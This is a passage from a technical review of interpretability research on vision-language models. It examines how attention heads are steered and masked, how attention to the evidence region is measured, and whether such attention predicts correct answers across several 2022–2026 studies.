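By contrast, none of Kadir and Sonntag's 12 sets steered the answer reliably better than random sets from the same layers. The set found with Gandikota and Bau's method on comics scored −0.003. A single random set is a poor baseline, because individual sets of 100 random heads scored from −0.34 to 0.84. Some controlled the answer almost completely, and others pushed it the wrong way.

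Both studies' steering method may explain why random heads do so well. Before the softmax, they add a number $\beta$ to a head's score for every image token in the chosen region, subtract it for every other image token, and leave the scores of text tokens unchanged. Adding $\beta$ multiplies a token's weight by $e^\beta$ before the weights are scaled to sum to one.

Both studies set $\beta$ to 10,000. Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so a boost this large gives the chosen region practically all of the head's attention, including what would normally go to text, although Gandikota and Bau describe the attention to text as untouched. Even a randomly chosen head that rarely attends to images is forced to attend to that region, so steering it reveals little about what it normally does. This also fits the finding that steering all 1,152 heads at once reduces the output to nonsense,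 since no head can then attend to the prompt.

A smaller $\beta$ preserves more of a head's normal behavior. Suppose one head gives 18 percent of its attention to the picture and another gives 5 percent, which are close to the averages for the discovered and random sets. Suppose also that each head spreads that attention evenly over four photographs. With $\beta=3$, the chosen photograph gets about 52 percent of the first head's attention and 21 percent of the second's. With $\beta=10{,}000$, it gets 100 percent of both heads' attention.

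Kadir and Sonntag tried $\beta=3$ in a small pilot. Their two most necessary sets now scored 0.869 and 0.789, while the random sets averaged −0.103 and 0.204. The gaze-score set from comics also beat its random sets, 0.308 to −0.134, but the one from photographs did not. They compared each set with only five random sets, so a set no better than random would beat all five one time in six.

Gandikota and Bau also varied the steering strength, and took the result at $\beta=10$ (79.8 percent) as evidence that gentler steering works. But $e^{10}$ is about 22,000, enough to move over 99 percent of the second head's attention to the chosen photograph. Their next lower setting was 1, at which gaze heads reached 33.2 percent and random heads 4.5 percent. They skipped the range where discovered heads differed most clearly from random ones in the pilot.

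Their result still deserves more weight than a single comparison that could be due to chance, because they repeated the test with sets of 5 to 200 heads, and the random sets from this range of layers always stayed below 16 percent. A control group drawn from all heads with below-median gaze scores reached 38.6 percent, which confirms that the choice of control matters, but that is still less than half the gaze heads' figure.

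Differences between the two tasks could also matter. A multiple-choice answer requires the model to match an object to its letter in the prompt, which may be harder when 100 heads can no longer attend to text. A free description of a panel depends less on the prompt. Gandikota and Bau also count garbled answers as failures, whereas Kadir and Sonntag compare only the probabilities of the four letters, so even a badly disrupted model gets a score.

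Later evidence, obtained without the extreme boost, supports the gaze heads. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) used activation patching, which copies part of the model's internal state from one run into another. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B strips of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked questions such as "What is the letter inside the star?" A second run used a different picture and question, with the answer in another panel.

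When the researchers copied the queries of the 100 published gaze heads from the second run into the first, the model gave the letter from the other panel 64.2 percent of the time. Copying the queries of random heads had this effect at most about 2 percent of the time. The copied queries come from normal processing, so the heads attend as they might on any other question. Gaze heads therefore help direct what the model reads, at least in this task, although strong steering is a poor way to show it.

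Steering also works less well in some models. Gandikota and Bau reached only 39.0 percent in LLaVA-1.5-13B and 35.3 percent in LLaVA-NeXT-7B, where random heads reached 26.7 percent. They suggest that small sets of gaze heads may require a vision encoder trained with the language model, which these models lack. But they also had to squash the wide strips into a square for LLaVA, which left each panel four image tokens wide. Since Kang and colleagues located objects well with three heads in LLaVA-1.5, weak steering there does not mean that no head follows the object.

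### Why the studies favor different reading positions

Park and colleagues harmed the model's performance most by intervening on heads chosen at the answer tokens, while Kadir and Sonntag got the highest necessity scores from heads chosen at the words of the question. Both studied Qwen3-VL-8B, so a difference between models cannot explain why their results differ.

The disagreement depends partly on how many heads the researchers mask. The table shows Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy on RefCOCO in Park and colleagues' test. Lower accuracy means the masked heads mattered more.

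| Heads masked | Chosen at answer tokens | Chosen at words of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 84.1 | 79.9 |
| 10 | 33.4 | 80.5 |
| 20 | 20.4 | 51.1 |
| 50 | 9.3 | 7.2 |

Masking 10 or 20 heads does much more damage when the heads are chosen from the answer tokens. At 50, the other set does slightly more damage, as it also does in InternVL3.5-8B. Kadir and Sonntag masked 100 heads, so their result doesn't directly contradict the result at 20.

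The length of the answer also matters. To write a box, the model generates a series of coordinate tokens and can attend to the image again at each one. Park and colleagues choose heads that are active while the model writes boxes, then mask them during the same kind of writing. Kadir and Sonntag read the probability of a single letter at the end of the prompt, so the model never reaches most of the positions where such heads would be active.

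Their results fit this explanation. When they hid the picture from the most necessary set of heads only at the words of the question and its options, the score was 0.140, at least as high as when they hid it everywhere. When they hid it only at the last prompt token, the score was zero. The model had apparently extracted what it needed from the picture by the end of the prompt.

The gap narrows when the question requires some searching. On the grids of four photographs, heads found with ordinal questions scored slightly higher when chosen at the answer tokens than at the question's words (0.226 versus 0.194 for comics and 0.268 versus 0.222 for photographs). Heads found with referring questions still scored higher when chosen at the question's words.

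The studies also mask the heads differently. Kadir and Sonntag only hide the picture from the heads, while Park and colleagues remove everything the heads contribute, including what they copy from text. A head that helps carry the meaning of the phrase to the answer would count as necessary in the second test but might not in the first.

The patching experiments by Gandikota and colleagues suggest why no single position is best. Different heads do different jobs at different points in the prompt. At the word "star", 16 heads in layers 15 to 21 match the word with the picture and identify the panel it refers to. When the researchers replaced these heads' outputs with those from the run about another panel, the answer moved to that panel in 85.9 percent of cases. Another 16 heads carry the result to the end of the prompt. There, 32 gaze heads, which the researchers found by patching, use it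 to read the letter from the panel.

Heads at the question's words therefore help to find the relevant part of the image, and heads at the answer help to read it. A score computed at only one position will mostly pick up heads that do one of these jobs. The evidence for this division comes mainly from strips of shapes and letters, where each step is unusually easy to isolate, and the division may be less clear for questions about crowded photographs.

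### Four heads in a reasoning model

The models discussed so far answer directly or after a short response. In *Look at Where You Think*, Wang, Wu and Wang (2026) ran a masking test on Qwen3.5-4B in thinking mode, where the model writes thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers.

Most of this model's layers compress all the tokens so far into a fixed-size summary, so they have no attention weights on individual image tokens to inspect. Only eight layers have ordinary attention heads, 128 in total.

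The researchers ranked these heads on 96 questions with annotated boxes. For each head, they compared the share of its image attention inside the box, $p_G$, with its average share in two control boxes of the same size, $\bar p_C$:

$$\text{score}=\log(p_G+\epsilon)-\log(\bar p_C+\epsilon)$$

The constant $\epsilon$ prevents taking the logarithm of zero. This score corrects for the weakness of the plain sum because it is 0 for a head that spreads its attention evenly, whatever the size of the box, and does not rise just because a head attends more to the picture. When Wang and colleagues repeated the ranking on V*, six of the top eight heads were the same.

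They then set the output of the top four heads to zero and tested the model on V*, HR-Bench 4K and TreeBench, which all ask about details in high-resolution images. Accuracy fell from 74.1 to 60.3 percent. Zeroing four random heads from the same layers instead left accuracy at 73.5 percent, 13.2 points higher. This gap was 14.1 points on V*, 15.0 on HR-Bench 4K and 9.1 on TreeBench.

Four heads are few for such a loss, but the model has only 128 ordinary heads, so they make up about 3 percent of the total. That is a larger fraction than the 20 heads Park and colleagues masked in any of their four main models. The model also remained far more accurate than theirs did on RefCOCO. Some image information may reach the answer through the other layers, which the experiment left intact.

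The loss could have come from damage to the reasoning that leads to the answer. To check this, Wang and colleagues made the model choose an option without reasoning first. They selected eight heads on 96 V* questions and tested on the other 95. Zeroing those heads lowered accuracy from 52.6 to 36.8 percent, while zeroing random heads from the same layers left it unchanged. The heads evidently matter for the answer itself, although the difference is only 15 questions.

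### How to read a drop after masking

If masking the chosen heads lowers performance and masking random heads from the same layers does not, that is good evidence that the model uses the chosen heads for the task. Using a single random set as the control is less of a problem here than it is for steering, because the 250 random sets in Kadir and Sonntag's necessity test had nearly the same effect. Park and colleagues' large drops are therefore unlikely to depend on an unlucky choice of random heads.

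A result with no drop is much harder to interpret, because the model may have another route to the same information. Gandikota and colleagues stopped their 32 gaze heads from attending to the picture, and the model still gave the right letter 88.2 percent of the time. The heads looked nearly useless in this test because information about the letter had also passed from the picture to the tokens between the word "star" and the end of the prompt. When the researchers blocked that route too, only 2.6 percent of the answers were still right.

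In the reverse experiment, the researchers hid the image from every head at every token, except at the word "star" and in the 32 gaze heads at the end of the prompt. The model still answered correctly 95.1 percent of the time, compared with 4.8 percent when random heads replaced the gaze heads. The gaze heads are therefore enough to read the letter, although the model can normally read it without them. The last-token heads with near-zero necessity scores in Kadir and Sonntag's study may likewise have a backup.

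A drop also doesn't show what information the heads were carrying. In the shapes-and-letters task, 16 heads pass the panel's location to the end of the prompt. Blocking them from reading the text left only 7.8 percent of answers unchanged. At that step, these heads copy from the word "star" and don't need to attend to the picture. Zeroing a head's whole output can remove this location information along with any visual detail, so a large drop could mean that the model lost the location, the detail it had found there, or both.

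Setting a head's output to zero can also hurt performance because later layers may never have received such an input in training. Replacing the output with its average over many prompts would be a milder test. Comparisons with random heads only partly control for this problem, because removing a head with large outputs changes the input to later layers more than removing one with small outputs.

Masking shows what happens when researchers disable working heads. The drop in Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy shows that many correct answers depend on four heads, but it does not show that those heads failed in the 26 percent of cases that the intact model got wrong. Testing that requires measuring where the heads were attending when the model gave those wrong answers.

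## Measuring where the model looks when it answers wrongly

To find out where a model looks when it answers wrongly, researchers need questions for which they know what region of the image contains the evidence. They run the model, sort its answers into right and wrong, and measure how much attention the model gave that region in each group.

Several studies have found strong attention to the evidence region even when the model answered wrongly. Most of them average over many errors and over all the heads in a layer, so their results do not show how many individual errors fit this pattern or whether localization heads produce it.

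### Early examples

In *Weakly Supervised Grounding for VQA in Vision-Language Transformers*, Khan, Kuehne and colleagues (2022) trained a model to answer questions without giving it object locations, then compared its attention with the true object boxes in GQA, a benchmark of questions about everyday scenes. In a few example pictures, the model attended to the right object even though its answer didn't match the expected one.

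One of these mismatches was hardly an error, since the model answered "airplane" and the benchmark expected "aircraft". The examples were also not typical. For the full test, the researchers averaged the most-attended points of all the heads and checked whether the average fell inside the true box. It did 34 to 37 percent of the time for the three versions of their model that they compared with other models. Always pointing at the center of the picture scored 33 percent.

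A year later, *Towards Perceiving Small Visual Details in Zero-shot Visual Question Answering* (Zhang, Khayatkhoei and colleagues, 2023) suggested that a model may locate the right part of the image but fail to make out what is there, citing BLIP-2's misreading of "moma" as "ama". It also proposed an indirect test, cropping the image where the model's own attention or gradients point and checking whether accuracy improves. If it does, the model must have had some information about where the answer was. *MLLMs Know Where to Look*, by the same group, measured attention to the evidence directly.

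### Relative attention and the attention ratio

For that measurement, Zhang and colleagues read the attention from the token that starts the answer and average it over all the heads in a layer. Attention sinks would dominate a raw map of this kind, so the researchers run the model twice on the same picture. One run uses the question $q$, and the other uses a generic instruction $q'$, "Write a general description of the image." The relative attention at a place $p$ in the picture is

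$$A_{\text{rel}}(p)=\frac{A(p\mid q)}{A(p\mid q')}$$

If a background sink gets a weight of 0.10 under both the generic instruction and the question, its relative attention is 0.10 / 0.10 = 1. If the word on a sign gets 0.01 under the generic instruction and 0.04 under the question, its relative attention is 0.04 / 0.01 = 4. The division also cancels any fixed bias toward the middle of the picture.

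The attention ratio compares the evidence box $B$ with other boxes of the same size:

$$\text{attention ratio}=\frac{\sum_{p\in B}A_{\text{rel}}(p)}{\text{average of this sum over all boxes of the same size}}$$

Suppose the evidence box covers 12 image tokens and their relative attention adds up to 30. If the total for boxes of that size is 12 on average, the ratio is 30/12 = 2.5. A ratio of 1 would mean the evidence box gets the same attention as an average box of that size.

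Zhang and colleagues interpret such values using Markov's inequality, under which at most $1/k$ of a set of non-negative numbers can be $k$ or more times their average. With a ratio of 2.5, at most 40 percent of the boxes can hold at least as much relative attention as the evidence box. This is a weak guarantee, because a box of three by four tokens has 462 possible positions on a 24-by-24 grid, and up to 184 of them could hold that much. The real number is probably much smaller, but the ratio alone doesn't establish this.

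The attention ratio also differs from the evidence share because it measures how much the question shifts attention. A token whose weight rises from 0.00001 to 0.00008 has a relative attention of 8, although the model hardly attends to it. A large sign may already receive so much attention under the generic instruction that its relative attention stays near 1 even when the question is about the sign.

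The researchers applied the measure to TextVQA. The dataset has boxes around pieces of text but does not mark which box contains the answer, so they annotated the answers by hand. They kept the 4,370 of 5,000 questions whose picture contains only one instance of the thing asked about. For example, they dropped a question about what drink is for sale if the picture showed two different cans. This makes the evidence region unambiguous, but it removes pictures in which the model would have to choose between similar objects.

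In all four models tested (BLIP-2, InstructBLIP, Qwen-VL and LLaVA-1.5), the average attention ratio was well above 1 in most layers, and it was similarly high for right and wrong answers. The wrong-answer averages include many errors, since the paper's accuracy figures imply that LLaVA-1.5 answered about 47 percent of these questions correctly and BLIP-2 about 23 percent.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models' trouble with small details is mainly in perceiving them, not locating them. The similar averages suggest that, on these questions, the models don't locate the evidence much worse when they answer wrongly than when they answer correctly. But the averages don't establish that the models had located the evidence in most of the questions they got wrong.

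### Evidence tokens compared with the rest of the image

In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for the same pattern in newer models and more kinds of pictures. They used VisualCoT, a dataset of questions from several older benchmarks, with boxes that people drew around the evidence for each answer. They chose four of those benchmarks, which cover text in everyday scenes, scanned documents, receipts and infographics.

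For each layer, they averaged the attention over heads and compared the attention per token inside and outside the evidence region. They also call this relative attention, but they divide by the attention an average token receives instead of the attention under a generic prompt, so their measure doesn't correct for attention sinks.

In the examples from LLaVA-1.5-7B, the first layer spread its attention almost evenly over the image, layers 6 to 11 attended to the image only weakly, and layers 16 to 26 concentrated on a few small areas that matched the evidence. Across six models from the LLaVA, Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma 3 families, the deeper layers gave evidence tokens more attention than other image tokens, whether the answer was right or wrong.

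The paper illustrates three kinds of error with attention on the evidence:

- **False rejection:** the model declines to answer although the picture contains the answer. The prompt instructs it to decline if it finds no relevant evidence, which may make this error more common.
- **Hallucination:** the model answers with something that is not in the picture. In the example, it connects the brand name "logitech" with a "nano receiver".
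- **Partly correct answer:** the model gives only some of the correct answer.

The paper's rule for whether a partly correct answer counts as wrong is hard to reconstruct. The paper defines exact match as complete agreement with the expected answer and F1 as the degree of word overlap. Under those definitions, average exact match cannot exceed average F1, but the paper reports an exact match of 48.4 and an F1 of 27.8 for LLaVA-NeXT-7B on TextVQA. The exact-match scores probably come from a looser rule, such as accepting any response that contains the expected answer. A stricter rule would count more answers as wrong, which could change the average attention measured for wrong answers.

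Liu and colleagues use AUROC to measure how well attention locates the evidence. This is the probability that a randomly chosen evidence token receives more attention than a randomly chosen token from elsewhere in the image. A score of 50 percent is chance, and 100 percent means every evidence token receives more attention than every other image token. The table shows averages over the four groups of questions. The last column gives results for their full method, which uses only the top 10 percent of layers, ranked by their performance on 100 sample questions.

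| Model | Earlier half of the layers | Later half | Selected tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B | 68.2 | 78.0 | 83.6 |
| LLaVA-13B | 73.1 | 76.9 | 84.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 59.4 | 79.5 | 85.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 51.3 | 67.6 | 79.1 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 56.5 | 65.9 | 80.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 55.4 | 68.1 | 81.2 |

The later layers find the evidence better in every model, and a few well-chosen layers do better still. Their depth varies by model. They are layers 14, 15, 17 and 19 of 32 in LLaVA-1.5-7B, and layers 18, 22 and 24 of 28 in Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

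An AUROC of 80 can still leave many other tokens ranked above the evidence. If 10 of an image's 576 tokens contain evidence, an evidence token ranks below about 113 of the other 566 on average. AUROC also ignores how much the tokens' weights differ. If every evidence token had twice the weight of every other token, the AUROC would be 100, but the evidence share would be only 3.4 percent.

These scores combine right and wrong answers, so they show that attention is often on the evidence, but not that it is there when the model answers wrongly. Only the comparison by layer addresses errors.

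In photographs, evidence tokens could rank above average in that comparison even if the question had no effect on the model's attention, because written text may attract attention whatever the question is, and the rest of the picture includes a lot of wall and sky. This is less of a problem for receipts and documents, where most of the surroundings are also text. Zhang and colleagues' relative attention reduces the problem in photographs too, because text that always stands out also does so under the generic prompt.

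### When the whole picture is text

The problem is smaller still when the image is a page of text. *Magnifying What Matters* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that read long passages as images, which can take fewer tokens than reading them as text. The main test used HotpotQA, in which two of ten paragraphs contain the facts needed for the answer. The program that draws the page records the position of every word, so the researchers know exactly which image tokens overlap the evidence.

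The tests covered Qwen3-VL-8B, InternVL3.5-8B, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking and Glyph, a version of GLM-4.1V trained further for this task. Attention was measured from the last token of the question, as a percentage of the layer's average. In roughly the first half of the layers, attention to both evidence tokens and other tokens stayed near 100 percent. Attention to the evidence then rose sharply in the middle layers and stayed high through the last layer.

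The curves for wrong answers had the same shape as those for right answers. They were slightly lower, most visibly in the two GLM models, but still well above the curves for the rest of the page. The pattern also appeared on three other sets of questions. Zeng and colleagues call it "localization without utilization", meaning the model finds the evidence but doesn't use it.

The name is accurate only if the model could read the evidence. In the paper's main experiments, the letters are 9 pixels high, and a typical page has about 805 text tokens in 268 image tokens, or about three per image token. Some of the errors could therefore be resolution failures. Enlarging the evidence on the page corrected many of the errors, but larger letters are both easier to read and more prominent, so this result doesn't show whether the original letters were too hard to read or not prominent enough.

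Models also differ in how strongly they localize the evidence. Zeng and colleagues rank the image tokens by attention and score the ranking with NDCG, which is higher when evidence tokens are nearer the top and equals 1 for a perfect ranking. On HotpotQA, Qwen3-VL-8B's score rises from 0.634 in the earlier half of the layers to 0.709 in the later half, while GLM-4.1V's rises only from 0.610 to 0.636. The early layers' scores are probably close to chance, because attention there hardly distinguishes the evidence from the rest of the page. If so, GLM-4.1V's later layers rank the evidence only slightly better than chance, although their average attention to it is higher.

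### What an average over errors can hide

All three studies support their main claim with averages, and a high average doesn't mean that most errors fit the pattern. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong answers. In 40 of them the attention ratio is 3, and in the other 60 it is 0.8. The average is

$$\frac{40\times 3+60\times 0.8}{100}=1.68$$

In most of the errors, the right region got less attention than a typical box, although the average suggests that the model attended to it.

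A narrow confidence interval would not reveal the problem. With the same mixture and 2,300 errors, roughly the number LLaVA-1.5 made on the TextVQA questions, the 95 percent interval would run from about 1.64 to 1.72. It would estimate the mean precisely, even though no error had a ratio near it. Attention ratios are especially prone to this problem because they can't fall below 0 but can be very large, so a few extreme cases can raise the mean considerably.

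*Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined 100 of LLaVA-1.5's errors on the adversarial part of POPE. In about 15 of them, attention formed a single tight cluster on the relevant object. In one of these, the model attended only to a chair but answered "No" when asked whether there was one.

The count confirms that such errors occur, but suggests they are a minority on this benchmark. The count probably understates their share of errors where the object is present. Many POPE questions are about absent objects, and a model that wrongly answers "yes" to one of them has no correct region to attend to. If 60 of the 100 errors were of that kind, the 15 cases would make up 38 percent of the remaining 40. Requiring a single tight cluster is also stricter than requiring an above-average ratio.

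Other studies find that attention often misses the target:

- *Do MLLMs Really See It* (2026) measured attention to the target object in GQA scenes with many objects and found it consistently low in every model tested.
- *ActiveScope* (2026) reports that Qwen3-VL's attention often highlights the wrong region when it looks for the small targets in V*. In one example it picks out a rock instead of a dog.
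- *Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) used object boxes on POPE to measure how much of the attention-based interaction between image tokens involved the relevant region. The figure was 13.1 percent for right answers and 4.2 percent for wrong ones.

The type of question may explain much of the disagreement. Zhang et al., Liu et al. and Zeng et al. all asked about written text, which is visually distinctive and often the only thing in the picture that could answer the question. That makes it easier to find than a small dog among rocks. The evidence that models attend to the right place when they answer wrongly is therefore stronger for reading text than for finding objects in crowded scenes.

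### A layer's average and its heads

The three main studies compare right and wrong answers using attention averaged over all the heads in a layer, so it is impossible to tell from them what the localization heads did. Suppose a layer has 32 heads, and a head that spread its attention evenly over the image would put 2 percent on the evidence region. The layer's average would be 5 percent if two heads put 50 percent there and the other 30 spread theirs evenly, but also if all 32 heads put 5 percent there.

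In the second case, no head has clearly located the object. On a particular question, the localization heads could even have attended to the wrong object, while the other heads attended to the right one just enough to keep the layer's average above the even share.

Some indirect evidence suggests that the layer averages and the localization heads are related. The two heads that Kang and colleagues selected most often in LLaVA-1.5-7B are in layer 14. Zhang and colleagues chose the same layer of that model for their attention maps, and it is one of the four layers that Liu and colleagues selected. These last two groups both used TextVQA samples to choose their layers, so their agreement is not surprising. Kang and colleagues, however, used RefCOCO pictures and a different kind of score. The papers may number the layers slightly differently, though.

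Zeng and colleagues scored every head separately and found that many heads in the later layers, not just a few isolated ones, ranked the evidence well. However, those scores combine right and wrong answers. A direct test would select localization heads on one set of questions and then, for each wrong answer on another set, measure how much of their attention falls on the evidence.

The layer that attends most strongly to the evidence also changes from question to question. In *ConFoThinking*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) recorded this layer in Qwen3-VL-8B for each VisualCoT question. The most common one, layer 22, was the strongest for only 19.3 percent of the questions. A curve of layer averages can therefore make attention look weaker than it is on individual questions. But picking the strongest layer for each question would exaggerate attention, since the highest of 36 noisy values will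 often be above average by chance.

### Competition from the wrong region

The evidence region can get more attention than average and still get less than another part of the picture, so a stricter comparison is with the region the model wrongly chose.

Wu and colleagues made this comparison on V* with a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that can zoom in on part of the image by writing the coordinates of a box. They selected cases where the model answered wrongly and its box barely overlapped the true one (intersection over union below 0.1). The true region received more attention than the model's box in the middle layers, but this could reverse in the late layers. The same shift appeared in a second model, Pixel Reasoner.

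They interpret this as attention drifting away from the target while the model writes the coordinates. The late shift could also be a result of the mistake rather than its cause. The attention average includes text that the model generates, so the model may attend to the wrong box because it has already selected it. Attention in the middle layers is better evidence that the model had some information about the true location, although these curves are also averages over errors and heads.

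*Mind's Eye* (2026) tested models on visual puzzles with several answer options. When models answered correctly, they attended more to the correct option than to the others. When they answered wrongly, their attention to the correct option and to the one they chose was statistically indistinguishable. This was also true of relative attention.

In such a case, both options could have an attention ratio well above 1. The model would seem to be looking in the right place, but it would not have singled out the correct option. Something similar happened with the row of bananas, where a localization head attended to both the third and the fourth from the right.

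### Attention without the content

Even if a localization head puts most of its attention on the evidence, the vector it copies from there may be very short or lack the relevant detail. Liu and colleagues say the models perceived the evidence, but list as a limitation that attention may not capture everything about how a model locates it.

*Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory* (2026), a study of language models without images, shows how researchers could check what the heads copy. Models had to say whether a letter matched an earlier one in a list. The study focused on misses, in which a model reported no match although there was one. It measured where the five most important heads attended and used a classifier, trained on correct trials, to read the answer from those heads' outputs.

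On 41 to 57 percent of the misses, the heads attended to the correct line, but their outputs already pointed to the wrong answer. On another 27 to 43 percent, the outputs pointed to the right answer, but the models lost it in later layers. An attention map would look right in both groups, although the errors arose at different steps.

The classifier may be less reliable on misses than on the correct trials it learned from. The task also involves no picture, so the proportions may be quite different in vision-language models. But unlike the image studies, the experiment separately measures, for each error, where particular heads attended and what they passed on.

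*InCue* (2026) shifts a model's attention toward the relevant region of an image as it answers, and gives a few examples of what can still go wrong after attention reaches the target. When the target was extremely small, concentrating attention on it hardly helped the correct answer, because the image tokens had already lost the detail. In other failures, the model relied on what is usual, such as fire hydrants being red, or started out so confident in a wrong answer that the correct one became more likely but did not overtake it.

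## How well attention to the evidence predicts a correct answer

Attention to the evidence doesn't guarantee a correct answer, but it could still help predict one. Studies seem to disagree about whether models attend to the evidence more strongly when they are right. In one study, the correlation between attention and correctness is 0.001 across a sample of 3,090 questions. In another, attention to the evidence is twice as high for right answers as for wrong ones.

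*Attention in Reasoning* (2022) found that accurate attention generally went with correct answers in older question-answering networks, but there were many exceptions. Some answers were wrong despite reasonable attention, and others were right despite misplaced attention. One reason a model can answer correctly without looking at the relevant region is that some questions have predictable answers.

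### Sharp attention maps

The near-zero correlation appears in two papers, *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* and *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026). They count as one result, because all seven people who wrote the first paper also co-wrote the second, and both report the same correlations from the same questions. The abstract that Mann and colleagues posted on the ICLR conference website mentions more than 50,000 samples, but the correlations come from 3,090.

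Of these questions, 1,000 come from the adversarial part of POPE, 1,000 ask for a count, 1,000 ask about spatial relations, and 90 are open-ended. The models are LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B.

The researchers wanted to know whether an answer is more trustworthy when the attention map looks sharp. For each layer, they average the map over all heads and all answer tokens, scale it to sum to one, and compute its entropy:

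$$H=-\sum_{s}m_s\ln m_s$$

Here $m_s$ is the share of the attention on patch $s$. Attention spread evenly over $n$ patches has an entropy of $\ln n$, which is 0 for a single patch and about 6.36 for all 576 patches in LLaVA-1.5. The papers call this spatial entropy, but it doesn't depend on which patches are neighbors, unlike the measure Kang and colleagues used to choose heads. A second measure counts the separate clusters among the most-attended patches.

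In this mix of questions, the sharpness of the attention map is of almost no use in predicting whether the answer is right. Correctness had a correlation of −0.012 with the map's entropy (95 percent interval −0.047 to 0.024) and 0.001 with its number of clusters (−0.034 to 0.036).

A classifier trained on answers labeled right or wrong did little better. It used 11 features of the attention maps to predict whether an answer was right, and its accuracy was 52 to 55 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent if right and wrong answers were equally common.

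In a separate test on LLaVA-1.5 and POPE, a neural network used attention maps to predict whether answers were correct, with an AUROC of 0.725. AUROC measures how well a score separates right answers from wrong ones, and 0.5 is chance. The network's input was the full map from each of the 32 layers (18,432 numbers) instead of a few summary features. Attention therefore contains some information about correctness that entropy and cluster counts discard. The network might have scored higher with more training data, since its first layer alone has about 19 million weights and the POPE sample has only 1,000 questions.

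Other signals predicted correctness much better. The table shows their AUROC on POPE.

| Signal | LLaVA-1.5-7B | PaliGemma-3B | Qwen2-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy and cluster count | 0.503 | 0.505 | 0.501 |
| Model's probability for its own answer | 0.541 | 0.554 | 0.532 |
| Agreement among ten sampled answers | 0.782 | 0.808 | 0.793 |
| Classifier on the vectors of the best layer | 0.956 | 0.738 | 0.971 |

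Agreement among sampled answers had a correlation of 0.43 with correctness, and when all ten answers agreed, they were right 90.8 percent of the time. The classifier on internal vectors needs only one run of the model, but on general questions from the VQAv2 benchmark it scored lower than PaliGemma's own answer probability (0.795 versus 0.892).

The models use the patches they attend to, even though the sharpness of the attention map doesn't predict whether the answer is correct. Masking the 30 percent of patches that received the most attention lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points in LLaVA-1.5 and 11.3 in PaliGemma.

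The sharpness of attention can mislead in both directions. In about 15 of the 100 sampled LLaVA-1.5 errors, attention was tightly clustered on the relevant object. In about 22 percent of the right answers, attention entropy was above 4.5, the value for an even spread over 90 patches. Most of those questions were about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy, so there was no small region to focus on.

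### Attention inside the evidence box

Wang and colleagues measured the attention of five localization heads in Qwen2.5-VL-3B, which answers directly, on 166 V* questions. At the position that produces the answer, the heads put 22.1 percent of their image attention inside the evidence box when the answer was right and 11.0 percent when it was wrong.

The box covers 0.83 percent of the image tokens on average, so a head that spread its attention evenly would put about that much inside it. On average, these heads favor the right place even when the answer is wrong, putting 11.0 percent of their attention in the box, roughly 13 times the even share. When the answer is right, they put 22.1 percent there, roughly 27 times the even share.

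Attention to the evidence only loosely predicts a correct answer. The model answered 63.4 percent of questions correctly in the quarter with the lowest evidence share and 90.7 percent in the quarter with the highest. Each quarter has 41 or 42 questions, so that is about 15 errors in the lowest quarter and 4 in the highest. The model sometimes answers wrongly despite attending very strongly to the evidence, but these cases are a small part of the errors here.

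The average of 11.0 percent also says little about a typical error. The correlation between evidence share and correctness is 0.24, and for a right-or-wrong outcome the correlation is

$$r=\frac{\bar x_{\text{right}}-\bar x_{\text{wrong}}}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

where $\bar x$ is the average share in each group, $s$ is the standard deviation of the share over all questions, and $p$ is the fraction of right answers. If the model answered about three-quarters of the questions correctly, then

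$$s\approx\frac{0.111\times 0.433}{0.24}\approx 0.20$$

A standard deviation of 20 points is about as large as the overall average. Since a share can't be negative, many questions probably had hardly any attention in the box and some had a great deal. The questions answered wrongly could easily include both kinds.

Larger boxes tend to receive more attention, and larger objects are easier to recognize, so size alone could produce some of the correlation. For Qwen3.5-4B, Wang and colleagues corrected for this by dividing each evidence share by the box's share of the image tokens. A value of 1 then means that the evidence receives only as much attention as it would if the heads spread their attention evenly across the image.

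They measured this ratio in four localization heads at the end of the question, before the model starts to reason. On V*, its median was 2.56 when the final answer was right and 1.44 when it was wrong. The ratio was above 1 for 80 percent of the right answers and 55 percent of the wrong ones. So in nearly half of the errors, these heads had not singled out the evidence by that point, though they might have done so later in the reasoning.

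The ratio predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.66. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one has the higher ratio about two times in three. The estimate is rough (95 percent interval 0.54 to 0.77) because the model made only 29 errors.

The direction of the effect is more certain than its size. Wang and colleagues repeated the evidence-share comparison in six models that answer directly, using the five top-ranked heads in each. In all 12 combinations of model and question set that they report, right answers had a higher average share than wrong ones, by 4.0 to 11.3 percentage points, and the confidence interval excluded zero in nine. The 12 results aren't independent, because the models answered many of the same questions and four of the six belong to the Qwen2.5-VL family. But the other two, LLaVA-OneVision-7B and InternVL3-8B, show the same pattern, so it isn't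 limited to one family.

### Attention to the right and wrong options

In a visual puzzle from *Mind's Eye*, a model might see a flat pattern and have to choose which of four folded shapes it makes. For 200 puzzles, the paper measured how much attention each option received while the model wrote out its reasoning, averaged over all heads in the last layer.

Attention on the correct option correlated with correctness at 0.34, and relative attention correlated at 0.41. When the model answered correctly, the correct option received 24 percent of the attention and the other options 16 percent each on average. When it answered wrongly, the option it chose received 18 percent and the correct one 17 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

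During the reasoning, the model's attention strongly favors the option it chooses only when the answer is right, and the chosen option hardly stands out in wrong answers. The model may attend to an option because it has already chosen it and is writing about it, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the same preference would then appear in wrong answers.

When the model answered wrongly, the correct option got 17 percent of the attention, almost the same as an incorrect option got when it answered correctly. The model therefore attended to the correct option no more than it would have attended to any other. *Mind's Eye* interprets this result as a failure to reason over correctly located information, but it fits a failure to locate the information at least as well.

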